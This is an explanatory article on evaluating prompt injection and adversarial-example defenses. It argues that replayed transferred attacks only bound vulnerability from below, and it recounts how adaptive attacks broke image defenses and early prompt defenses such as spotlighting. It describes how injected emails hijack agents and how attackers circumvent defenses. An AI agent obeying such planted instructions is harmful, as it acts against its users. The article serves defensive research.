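# Why transferred attacks can overstate the robustness of prompt injection defenses

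## What a transferred attack measures

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from text to produce text. The attacker plants instructions in content that the model will read for a user, and the model then acts on those instructions against that user. The most exposed systems are agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as email, a browser or a code shell. An agent that obeys a planted instruction can send a message, delete a file or move money. Companies and academic groups have published many defenses, and they often test them with transferred attacks, which are attacks that someone made earlier without using the defended system. A defense can stop nearly all of these attacks and still fail once an attacker adapts to it, largely because the transferred attacks were not designed to get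 past that defense.

In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Greshake, Endres and colleagues described the form of the attack that concerns agents and named it indirect prompt injection. They argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions. An LLM receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the tools have fetched as one run of text, and nothing in the format compels it to treat the fetched part only as information. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), a technical post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), places this among the old computer security problems caused by systems that fail to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

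*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a mild example from a public attack competition. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The agent calls its email tool, which returns the contents of the inbox as text for the agent to read. One message looks like marketing but contains an attacker's request to mark another email, a notice about a critical deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. If the injection works, the agent marks the notice as read and gives the user a summary that omits the deadline. The attacker only has to send one email and doesn't need to log in to anything.

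He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, write the same loop in symbols. At each step the agent has a context H, made up of the developer's system prompt s, the user's task t_u, the agent's earlier actions and the observations its tools returned. The model chooses its next action from H, the tools return a new observation, and both join the context for the next step. The attacker can write only into the observations. An attack succeeds when a check on the finished run finds that the agent completed the attacker's task. The user's task stays legitimate throughout, so an agent that refuses everything has not solved the problem. A fair test therefore also records utility, which is how often the agent completes the user's task.

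### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turned situations of this sort into a repeatable test that much of the later research uses. It simulates an office workspace (email, calendar, cloud drive), a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank, with 74 tools in total. A user task is an ordinary request, such as counting the day's appointments. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as getting the agent to send a link to a colleague. Placeholders inside emails, web pages and files mark where the attacker's text goes, in places where an outsider could plausibly write. The designers paired every user task with every injection task from the same environment. The 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks give 629 security cases, with 240 for the workspace, 105 for Slack, 140 for travel and 144 for banking. The collection has since grown to more than 900 combinations,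 according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

Ordinary code decides who won. Each task comes with a function that inspects the simulated environment after the run, to see for instance whether an email went out or money changed accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues rejected the alternative of a second language model as judge, because an injection that fools the agent may fool the judge as well. They compute three figures from these checks:

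- benign utility, the share of user tasks that the agent solves with no attack present;
- utility under attack, the share of security cases in which the agent solves the user's task without harmful side effects;
- targeted attack success rate, the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

Attack success rate (ASR) is usually the main metric reported, but a low ASR does not always mean resistance. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, because weaker models often accepted the injection but then failed at the attacker's task. It therefore helps to know whether an agent can do the injection task at all. AgentDojo can check this by running each injection task by itself, as though the user had asked for it.

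AgentDojo's designers wanted other researchers to add new attacks to the environment. They wrote that it was "not meant to be a static benchmark with fixed attacks", partly because it is extremely easy to build a weak defense that thwarts any specific attack. But AgentDojo ships with a few generic attacks, and He and colleagues, among others, use those as a fixed attack set, a published list of attack texts that researchers reuse unchanged. *StepGuard* (2026) still used AgentDojo in August 2026, alongside AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks in which some third-party instructions are helpful.

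### Where a transferred attack comes from

Some transferred attacks come from another model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the usual procedure, in which the attacker trains a substitute model, builds attacks on it with full access, and then tries them on the real target. With LLMs, the substitute is often an older or more open model. In the Google DeepMind report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) took attacks they had optimized against Gemini 2.0 and ran them on its successor, Gemini 2.5. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), a paper on image systems, defines a strict version called a transfer-only threat model, in which the attacker crafts an input on one system and tries it on another without adapting it to the target or getting feedback from it.

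Other transferred attacks are developed against the same system with its defense switched off. Shi and colleagues also did this, optimizing injections against an undefended Gemini 2.0 and then counting how many still worked with each of eight defenses turned on. The underlying model was the same throughout, but the injections were optimized without the defense in place. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) had warned about the equivalent test for image classifiers, in which researchers attack a plain classifier and replay the results on a version with an added protective step. If the protected version's weaknesses differ enough from the plain version's, it will look robust even though it still has many weaknesses.

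Fixed attack sets are the easiest source to use, but the developers of a defense can read them too. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, observe that many developers use known attacks when designing defenses, for instance as training data, and that the existing sets are small enough to overfit. The sets also become outdated, and Dziemian and colleagues criticize benchmarks that still include attacks written for model generations that hardly matter any more. The categories overlap somewhat, since every published set began as attacks on some earlier model.

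### What the attacker has to work with

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and controls, and what resources the attacker has. Three items in it are easy to confuse.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker sees how the defended system responds and uses that feedback to revise the attack. In the automated versions that Shi and colleagues built, one program proposes an injection, the target's response is scored, and the next proposal builds on that score. Transferred attacks are not revised using feedback from the defended system.

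An attacker's knowledge of the defense is separate from its access to feedback. The static attacker defined by He and colleagues knows every technical detail of the defense except secret credentials, but gets no feedback because it writes the injection beforehand and never queries the target. Participants in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues were closer to the reverse, since they watched the agents respond in real time, but the organizers had disguised the models' names and did not show them the full tool definitions. Knowledge of the defense is also separate from knowledge of the victim, such as the names of the user and the model. When Debenedetti and colleagues added the correct names to a generic injection, its success against GPT-4o rose only from 45.8% to 47.7%, whereas a wrong guess at either name cut it to about 23%.

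An attacker may practice on a copy of the system and then attack the target once, or may attack the target repeatedly. Practice is cheap. Shi and colleagues report that a highly successful injection against the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10 to develop.

The terms white-box and black-box describe an attacker's access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how small changes in the input would shift the output. A black-box attacker sees only outputs. Nasr and colleagues further distinguish black-box attackers who also receive the probabilities behind the output from those who see only the final text. Usage varies somewhat. NIST's definition of white-box includes knowledge of the training data and of any protections, which can mislead readers into thinking that a black-box attacker cannot know about the defense. The adaptive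 attackers of He and colleagues have only black-box access, but they know how the defense works.

That assumption goes back at least to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that the security of a military cipher should not depend on hiding its design. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) makes Kerckhoffs's principle the starting point for testing any machine learning defense, even when the attacker has only black-box access to the model. The principle allows limited secrets, such as keys in cryptography. The paper requires that a secret be easy to replace if it leaks and impossible to extract by querying the system. Randomness that the defense draws afresh for every input meets this standard, but a single random vector added to every output does not, because anyone who knows what the output should have been can subtract that from the actual output to recover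 the vector.

### Why the result is only a bound

Let T be the set of all attacks that the threat model allows and S the fixed set that a tester replays. For an attack a, let p(a) be its ASR on the defended system, counted over test cases. If every attack in S also belongs to T, then

average of p(a) over S ≤ highest p(a) in S ≤ highest p(a) in T.

An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, and the best attack in a larger collection is at least as good as the best in a smaller one. The right-hand term is the system's vulnerability V, and its robustness is 1 − V. So if replayed attacks succeed in 3% of cases, V is at least 3% and robustness is at most 97%. The transferred test gives a lower bound on vulnerability and therefore an upper bound on robustness. It doesn't give an upper bound on vulnerability, which is the bound a buyer of the defense cares about.

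Uesato and colleagues make the same argument in terms of loss, a measure of how badly a model errs. The true adversarial risk L is the model's average loss when every input is the worst one the attacker may choose. Any actual attack gives an estimate no higher than L, and they call the shortfall the model's obscurity to that attack. In ordinary machine learning, the error on a test sample is an unbiased estimate of future error, so a larger sample tends to make it more accurate. An attack's estimate of L is biased downwards, and adding test cases reduces its random error but not its bias.

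Even an attacker limited to the attacks in S can succeed more often than the average ASR or the best single attack's ASR indicates. Suppose a set holds two attacks and the test has ten cases; one attack works on two cases and the other on one different case. The average ASR is 15% and the better attack scores 20%, but an attacker who picks the right attack for each case succeeds on 30% of cases. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting this case-by-case figure. In AgentDojo, choosing the best of four stock wordings for each task raised success by about 10% over the strongest single wording.

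Because transferred ASR is a lower bound on V, a high value shows that the system is vulnerable, but a value of zero shows only that V is at least zero, which is always true. Shi and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 with 1,799 prompts that had succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0. The prompts succeeded 18% of the time against the new model. The researchers write that without further tests, they would have wrongly concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is. When they optimized attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, the success rate reached 94.6% in one calendar scenario. The two tests used different cases, so the difference between 18% and 94.6% doesn't cleanly measure how much the transferred attacks understated V, but 18% is clearly a poor estimate of how often the optimized attacks succeeded.

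An adaptive test also gives only a lower bound on vulnerability, though usually a tighter one because the search targets the system being tested. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation can never prove a defense robust and can at best fail to prove it broken. The inequality also doesn't guarantee that a particular adaptive search will beat a particular transferred attack, since it compares S with the best attack in T and a search may miss that attack. Shi and colleagues ran three kinds of search against eight defenses, and the transferred version did better in 8 of the 24 combinations. They suspect something like gradient masking, where a defense makes gradient-based search fail even though successful attacks still exist.

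All this depends on S lying within T. Suppose a developer claims protection against instructions in incoming email, and a tester's list includes attacks that require control of what the user types. Successes with those attacks do not count against the claim, so the tester has to remove them before averaging. Carlini and colleagues insist that an attack from outside the stated threat model may be useful research but does not break the defense.

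In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, participants saw the whole conversation before writing their injection and knew the exact action that the agent had to take, which is more than most real attackers know. The success rates are a lower bound on vulnerability to attackers with this much information, because the 464 participants were not the best possible attackers. For less informed attackers, the rates are not a bound in either direction. The organizers describe their results as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability because participants knew so much, but that does not strictly follow.

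### More than one try

By default, AgentDojo gives each attack one attempt per test case, but real attackers can often try again, for example by sending a second email. ASR@k is the share of test cases in which at least one of k attempts succeeds, and it can be far higher than the single-attempt figure. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that 20 in a row fail is 0.95^20, or about 0.36, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 64% of the time.

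The assumption that attempts are independent may be badly wrong. An ASR of 5% can also arise because an attack always works on one case in twenty and never on the rest. Repeating the attack then doesn't help, so ASR@20 is still 5%. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts, while an attacker whose messages the defender starts to block after the third attempt will do worse.

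LLMs choose their words partly at random, so the same injection can fail on one run and work on the next. CAISI measured the effect of repeating attacks on an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across five injection tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt at each attack to 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would succeed in practically every case, so in some cases nearly every attempt must have failed.

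Interpreting an ASR therefore requires knowing its denominator. In AgentDojo it is the number of security cases. Dziemian and colleagues divide by all attempts, including discarded drafts from participants who were still experimenting, and in most of their scenarios an attack also had to stay hidden from the user to count. They recorded 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts, or about 3%, with rates for individual models between 0.5% and 8.5%. A rate of 0.5% is less reassuring here than it would be in AgentDojo. At that rate, 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success, and participants averaged about 585 attempts each, though they spread them over 13 models and dozens of scenarios.

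## Image-classifier defenses that passed transferred attacks, 2013 to 2022

Researchers first found transferred attacks in image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported making a neural network mislabel every picture they tried, with changes that a person could hardly see. For an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest change r that makes the network label x + r as l. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Even when there was so much random noise that people could hardly read the digits, the network labeled about half of them correctly, but it labeled none of the adversarial versions correctly.

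Images altered to fool one network often fooled a second. Szegedy and colleagues split MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves of 30,000 training images. They trained two networks of different shapes on the first half and a third network on the second half. The altered images fooled the network they were made for every time, but fooled the other two only 5% to 26% of the time. The researchers then enlarged each change without altering its direction, from an average of about 0.06 per pixel to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The success rate on the other networks rose to between 22% and 98%, while random noise of the same size caused errors in under 3% of cases. None of the networks had any defense, yet a tester who replayed only the smaller changes could have credited one of them with 95% robustness.

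Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a reason why adversarial examples transfer between models. If a model computes a weighted sum w·x of the n pixel values in x, an attacker who may change each pixel by at most ε can increase the sum most by adding ε·sign(w), which raises the pixels with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights. The sum then grows by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. Because an image has many pixels, small changes to each one can add up to a large change in the sum. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave much like such sums, and that networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a change that misleads one tends to mislead another.

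The idea that networks are too linear led to the fast gradient sign method, an attack that needs very little computation. It computes the gradient of the network's loss once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. With ε = 0.25, one digit-recognition network mislabeled 89.4% of the altered images. The linearity explanation is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported that networks are less linear along the directions this attack picks than along random ones, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes the reasons for transfer as unknown, but mentions a newer suggestion that different networks learn the same fragile features from the data.

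### Attacks built on a substitute model

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used substitute models to attack commercial image classifiers. They trained each substitute on images they had sent to the service and the labels it returned. A classifier hosted by MetaMind mislabeled 84.24% of the adversarial examples they made with its substitute. Classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google mislabeled 96.19% and 88.94% of the examples made with substitutes that took only 800 queries each to train.

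The substitute doesn't have to be accurate. The researchers trained one, starting from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, and it labeled only 67% of test digits correctly. MetaMind's classifier still mislabeled 78.72% of the adversarial examples they made with it. The attacker uses feedback from querying the target to train the substitute, but doesn't revise the adversarial examples after seeing how the target responds to them, so they are still transferred attacks.

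How often adversarial examples transfer depends on the pair of models. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, made adversarial digits for five kinds of model and measured how often each kind mislabeled them. A decision tree, which classifies by a series of yes-or-no questions, mislabeled between 47.20% and 89.29% of the digits, depending on which kind of model they were made for. A neural network mislabeled between 0.82% and 38.27%, so a network with no defense could pass one of these tests. Part of the spread in these rates may come from the size of the changes to the digits, since the attack on decision trees made much smaller changes than the other attacks.

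Whether an attack transfers also depends on the attacker's goal. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that examples meant to cause any error transfer easily between large networks, but those meant to cause a particular wrong label rarely produce that label on a second network.

Testers had practical reasons to use substitute-model attacks. These attacks simulate an outsider attacking a remote service, and one set of images can be used against many targets. They also need no gradients from the defended network, which turned out to matter because many defenses worked mainly by degrading those gradients.

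### Gradient masking and defensive distillation

A very simple classifier shows how a defense can block the search for an attack without removing any errors. It reads a single number x and gives the wrong label whenever x is above 1. The true input is 0, and the attacker may move it by up to 2 in either direction. Let the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong label be

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − 1))),

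an S-shaped curve that passes one half at x = 1. With k = 5, the slope at x = 0 is about 0.033. That is small, but it shows which way the curve rises, and an attacker who keeps climbing soon passes 1. With k = 500, the curve is a cliff at x = 1 and almost perfectly flat elsewhere. The slope at 0 is now below 10^−200, which a computer working with ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The search never moves, and the measured ASR falls to zero. But the classifier still gives the wrong label for exactly the same inputs as before. The attacker can find one by guessing x = 1.5, or by climbing the gentler curve with k = 5 and carrying the answer over, which amounts to a transferred attack.

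Defensive distillation had much the same effect on real networks. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained a network whose scores they divided by a constant T, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. They trained a second network to reproduce those probabilities, again dividing by T, then ran it without the division. They reported that attack success fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. Their threat model gave the attacker access to the trained network, and they computed new adversarial examples on the distilled network rather than replaying old ones. But they used an attack algorithm that several of them had published earlier, and they hadn't adapted it to the defense.

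*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that distillation also stopped the fast gradient sign method. The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) slightly modified the original attack in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. By changing about 36 pixels per image, they made a distilled network give the wrong label they had chosen for 96.4% of MNIST digits. The modified attack succeeded on 86% of digits against an ordinary network, although they had tuned it for distilled ones.

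Carlini and Wagner also explained why the original attack had failed. Because training divides the scores by T, the network learns scores about T times larger. At T = 100, a measure of their overall size rose from 5.8 to 482. Without the division, nearly all the probability goes to one label and the slope of the probabilities vanishes, as it does on the curve with k = 500. The original attack avoided this flat region by using the slope of the raw scores. But it gave a change in a very low score, say from −100 to −90, as much weight as an equal change in the leading score, although only the second change affects the label. Distillation made that weakness far worse. The modified attack divided the scores by T again and then used the slope of the probabilities. A month later, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced three stronger attacks that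 succeeded in 100% of cases, with or without distillation.

Transferred examples also broke defensive distillation. In their study of substitute models, Papernot and colleagues found that the fast gradient sign method failed when they ran it directly on a distilled network. It succeeded at every distillation temperature they tried when they generated the images on an undistilled substitute and transferred them. The transferred attack exposed a weakness that the direct attack missed, because the substitute still had usable gradients.

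In the same study, transferred attacks fooled one adversarially trained network more often than direct attacks did, but fooled another less often. The first network was trained on changes of size 0.15. At ε = 0.3, it mislabeled 10.12% of examples computed directly on it and 38.54% of those transferred from a substitute. The second was trained on changes of size 0.3. At ε = 0.4, it mislabeled 29.56% of the direct examples and 10.30% of the transferred ones. A tester therefore needs to run both attacks and report the higher error rate.

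### The re-tests of 2017 and 2018

Some researchers left the classifier unchanged and added a detector, a program that tries to flag altered images using properties that adversarial examples seemed to have and natural images did not. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner re-tested ten such detectors against three attackers. The first doesn't know that a detector is present, the second knows how it works but not its exact parameters, and the third knows everything. The first attacker makes examples for the classifier alone, so this test is a transferred attack, and some detectors failed even that. For the other two attackers, Carlini and Wagner wrote new search objectives that favored images that fooled both the classifier and the detector. All ten detectors failed. The properties they relied on were mostly specific to the attacks that their designers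 had used for testing.

The next large re-test covered defenses whose designers had already tried to attack them with full access. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, took the papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. There were nine. Seven depended on what they call obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that the design of the defense makes unavoidable. They circumvented six of those completely and one partially, keeping to the threat model in each paper. Their results, given as the share of images that each defense still classified correctly under attack, were these:

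| Defense | What it does | Why gradients failed | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of on-off bits | No usable slope | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | No usable slope, randomness | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags images by their distance from neighboring ones | No usable slope | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random parts of the network | Randomness | 0% |
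| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and border at random | Randomness | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image toward a more typical one | Very long computation | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar generated one | Very long computation | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on attacks against the current network | They did not fail | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains partly on attacks against an earlier network | They did not fail | 15% |

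The rows are not a ranking, because the designers used different image collections and allowed changes of different sizes.

Thermometer encoding failed for the reason the simple curve illustrates. With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A slight change in the pixel usually leaves all ten bits unchanged, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. The designers built their own search for this format and reported 50% accuracy against it, or 80% with adversarial training. Examples transferred from another adversarially trained network lowered the 80% to 67%. This should have warned them that their search was weak, because an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it. Athalye and colleagues ran the real encoding forwards but computed gradients through a smooth approximation. Accuracy fell to 0% for the encoding alone and to 30%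 with adversarial training. The 30% is worse than adversarial training achieves without the encoding, because the network had trained against the designers' weaker search.

The designers tested random resizing against three attackers. The first attacked the original classifier, so this was a transferred attack. The second assumed one fixed resizing, and the third assumed a small group of them. Against the strongest attacker, the classifier was still right on 32.8% of the images it had labeled correctly before. The designers dismissed a search over many more resizings as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random resizings at each step of their search, and accuracy fell to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it worked in all ten runs. Averaging also defeated stochastic activation pruning, which its designers had tested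 only with attacks that took a single gradient step.

"Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations" reported over 60% accuracy for its best defenses. It included no successful white-box attack and credited much of the robustness to randomness that the attacker couldn't see. "PixelDefend" reported 46% accuracy and considered an attack through the whole system impractical, since it would have to trace gradients through a very long computation. Athalye and colleagues broke both defenses with approximate gradients. Their attack on Defense-GAN worked only 45% of the time, but they showed that a perfect version of the defense would have had 0% accuracy.

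Athalye and colleagues got past the distance-based detector with a transferred attack. Ignoring the detector, they made examples that the original classifier mislabeled with high confidence, and the detector missed them. The detector's designers had tried an adaptive attack of their own, but it was a poor one and failed.

### A defense that claimed only resistance to transferred attacks

Athalye and colleagues left out one ICLR 2018 defense, ensemble adversarial training, because its paper argued only for black-box security. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues showed that a network trained on one-step attacks against itself can learn to distort its own gradients near each training image. The one-step attack then produces weak examples, and the network may never learn to classify strong ones correctly. The researchers therefore added examples made for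 separately trained networks, whose gradients the network in training can't influence.

"Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" claimed strong robustness to black-box attacks on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and its best model won the first round of a 2017 competition for defenses. The paper didn't claim robustness against an attacker with the network's weights, so its claim matched the test, unlike the claims made for most of the circumvented defenses. Its revised abstract acknowledges that more elaborate black-box attacks later transferred much better and reduced the models' accuracy. Even a claim limited to transferred attacks therefore depends on which transferred attacks exist at the time of the test.

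### Why adversarial training held up better

In an early test of adversarial training, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit network on a mixture of ordinary images and images altered by the fast gradient sign method, which they recomputed as the network changed. The network's error rate on images altered using its own gradients fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its error rate on altered images transferred from the original network was slightly higher, at 19.6%. Researchers later came to treat transferred attacks succeeding more often than direct ones as a possible sign of gradient masking.

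Madry and colleagues (2018) kept the idea and replaced the one-step attack with a much stronger one. If θ stands for the network's weights, ℓ for its loss, and y for the true label of image x, their training looks for

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ],

where no pixel of the change δ may exceed ε. The inner maximum is the worst attack within the size limit, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to withstand it. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly. Madry and colleagues approximated it by projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and pulls the image back inside the limit whenever a step leaves it.

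This defense kept 47% accuracy in the 2018 re-test, on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 0.031 per pixel. Athalye and colleagues attacked it with gradient-based search, which worked as intended and succeeded on some images, but they could not bring accuracy below what the designers had claimed. This was probably because the training attack and the test attack were nearly the same kind of search. Distorting the network's gradients close to an image would have done little to lower the training loss, since an attack with many steps can often move past the distorted region. The reliable way to lower the loss was to classify the altered images correctly.

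Cascade adversarial training trains a network on many-step attacks made against an earlier network and one-step attacks made against the network itself. The paper that introduced it reported about 16% accuracy under a strong attack at ε = 0.015, while the method of Madry and colleagues kept over 70% at the same ε.

Adversarial training has considerable limits. At 47% accuracy under attack, the network still misclassifies more than half the images, and a better search for attacks could lower that figure. The protection also applies mainly to the kind of change used in training. Athalye and colleagues note that a network trained to resist small changes to every pixel gains only limited robustness to attacks that limit the change in another way, such as by its total size across the image. They also describe the method as difficult to apply to collections as large as ImageNet, because every training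 step requires a search for attacks.

*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) tested a new attack on 17 defenses based on adversarial training. For six of them, the attack brought accuracy more than 2% below the best earlier single attack. The paper attributes the difference to the quantity that many attacks try to increase, which is the score of the highest-scoring wrong label minus the score of the right label. In its one-dimensional example, an attacker starts at 0 and may move up to 2 in either direction. Lowering the right label's score pulls the search toward +2, where the classification stays correct, while raising the wrong label's score pulls it less strongly toward −2, where the attack would succeed. The search therefore moves toward +2 and fails. The gradient in this example is neither zero nor random, so checks for those faults would not detect the problem. The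 new attack spends its first steps on one score at a time and only then works on the difference.

### Defenses that had passed adaptive tests and checklists

By 2020, designers commonly included an adaptive attack in their own evaluations. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr et al. examined thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences whose designers had tried to evaluate them adaptively, and circumvented all of them. They had chosen the defenses to illustrate different lessons, so the result doesn't show that every defense of the period would have failed. It does show that a test described as adaptive may still use a weak attack. The designers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense, or had targeted a part of the system that wasn't responsible for its apparent robustness.

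A checklist looked like a cheaper safeguard. Athalye and colleagues had listed five signs that gradients may be masked:

- one-step attacks succeed more often than attacks with many steps;
- black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks;
- attacks with no limit on the size of the change succeed in fewer than 100% of cases;
- random guessing finds adversarial examples where gradient search does not;
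- allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.

The list of five signs of gradient obfuscation came with a warning that it might not cover every case. Other researchers nevertheless began to treat the absence of all five signs as evidence that a defense was robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) presented a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. It was parametric noise injection, a defense that adds random noise inside the network and learns how strong the noise should be. Its designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs.

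Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained image networks with and without the noise. In one comparison, on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs, a ten-step attack left the plain network with 50.94% accuracy and the noisy one with 60.60%, an apparent gain of almost ten percentage points. When they averaged the gradient over 25 random draws of the noise at each step, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, about six points below the plain network's. The ten-step attack with averaging reduced the noisy network's accuracy below the plain network's in all 16 variants they tested, across two network designs and two sizes of change to the image.

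Their results also suggest how the defense could pass the checklist. Even without averaging, the ten-step attack did more damage than a one-step attack, which left 71.24% accuracy, so the first warning sign was absent. The noise made the attack's search less efficient but did not stop it, and the checklist is designed to catch more visible failures. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding the averaged attack to the checklist but caution that even the longer list may miss some cases. The noisy network kept much of its accuracy in the re-test, presumably because of its adversarial training, but the claim that the noise had added to that accuracy failed.

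### What carries over to text

The logic of these re-tests applies equally to prompt injection, but the tools work less well on text. A pixel value can change by a tiny amount, and one gradient computation shows how to adjust every pixel at once. Athalye and colleagues could therefore repeat the step between 100 and 10,000 times and expect steady progress against an unprotected classifier. When the search failed on a defended classifier, they had reason to suspect that the defense was interfering with it. Text consists of separate units, so an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount. A gradient can suggest a replacement word, but the replacement may not help the attack. Gradient-based text attacks can thus fail even when no defense is interfering with them.

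Image researchers also had a clear way to measure how much an attack changed an image. When a paper claimed 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031, later attackers knew exactly how large a change they could make, and adversarial training had a definite set of attacks to search within the same limit. Prompt injection has no equivalent of ε, because someone who plants instructions in an email can write the whole message. Three of the five warning signs also have no direct equivalent, since they depend on the size of the change or on random guessing within a limit.

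The goals differ too, because many image tests count any wrong label as a success, whereas a prompt injection usually has to produce a particular action, such as a payment to the attacker's account. Liu and colleagues' finding that targeted examples rarely keep their target label when transferred is therefore a closer comparison than the high transfer rates for arbitrary errors, though it still concerns images. People can also write persuasive instructions by hand, read the agent's reply and try again, as participants in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues did, whereas hardly anyone could design an adversarial image by manually adjusting pixels.

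## How prompt injection defenses were first built and tested, 2022 to 2025

The first defenses against prompt injection were extra sentences in the prompt. Nasr and colleagues trace them to the release of GPT-3.5 in 2022, when developers noticed that an added line could sometimes stop a model from leaking information. Attackers soon learned to override such lines with counter-instructions. Nasr and colleagues sort the later defenses into four families by where they act. Prompting defenses change how untrusted text looks in the prompt, training defenses change the model, detectors screen text before the model reads it, and hidden checks test the text with something the attacker can't see. Another kind of defense restricts the agent's actions in advance and doesn't need to recognize injections. Most of the defenses in the four families later failed against attackers who adapted to them, though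 many had looked very strong in their first tests.

### Prompting

Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) described three versions. Delimiting puts a special symbol before and after the document. Datamarking replaces the spaces between the document's words with a symbol. Encoding converts the whole document into another notation, such as base64, which capable models can read directly. In each version, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text.

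Hines and colleagues at Microsoft generated 1,000 documents containing variations of one simple injection, an instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. They asked several GPT models to summarize the documents or answer questions about them. An attack counted as successful only if the keyword replaced the answer, so a proper summary that also mentioned the keyword counted as a failed attack. Without a defense, the attack succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo on between 50% and 60% of the documents in the summarization task. A warning in the system prompt barely helped. Delimiters cut the success rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. Datamarking did not lower performance on four standard benchmarks, but encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary language tasks, so the researchers recommended it only for stronger models such as GPT-4.

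Hines and colleagues reasoned about an adaptive attack but did not run one. They assumed that the attacker had read the entire system prompt, and concluded that delimiting would fail because the attacker could copy the delimiters. For datamarking, they suggested drawing a new random marker for every request. If the marker has k characters from an alphabet of N, the chance of guessing it is 1/N^k, which is about one in 24 million for five characters from an alphabet of 30. This calculation covers only attacks that need to reproduce the marker, and an attack does not need to do so if the model follows the injected instruction despite the marking.

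It is also unclear whether the marks work by showing the model where text came from. Shi and colleagues tested a version that inserts a marker every eight characters and found that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens (the short pieces in which a model reads text) in wording that typically triggers an injection. The markers would presumably be less effective against an injection that doesn't depend on such wording.

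Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still acts on it. When Nasr and colleagues ran AgentDojo's fixed attacks against agents defended by Spotlighting or prompt sandwiching, the attacks succeeded in as few as 1% of test cases.

### Training

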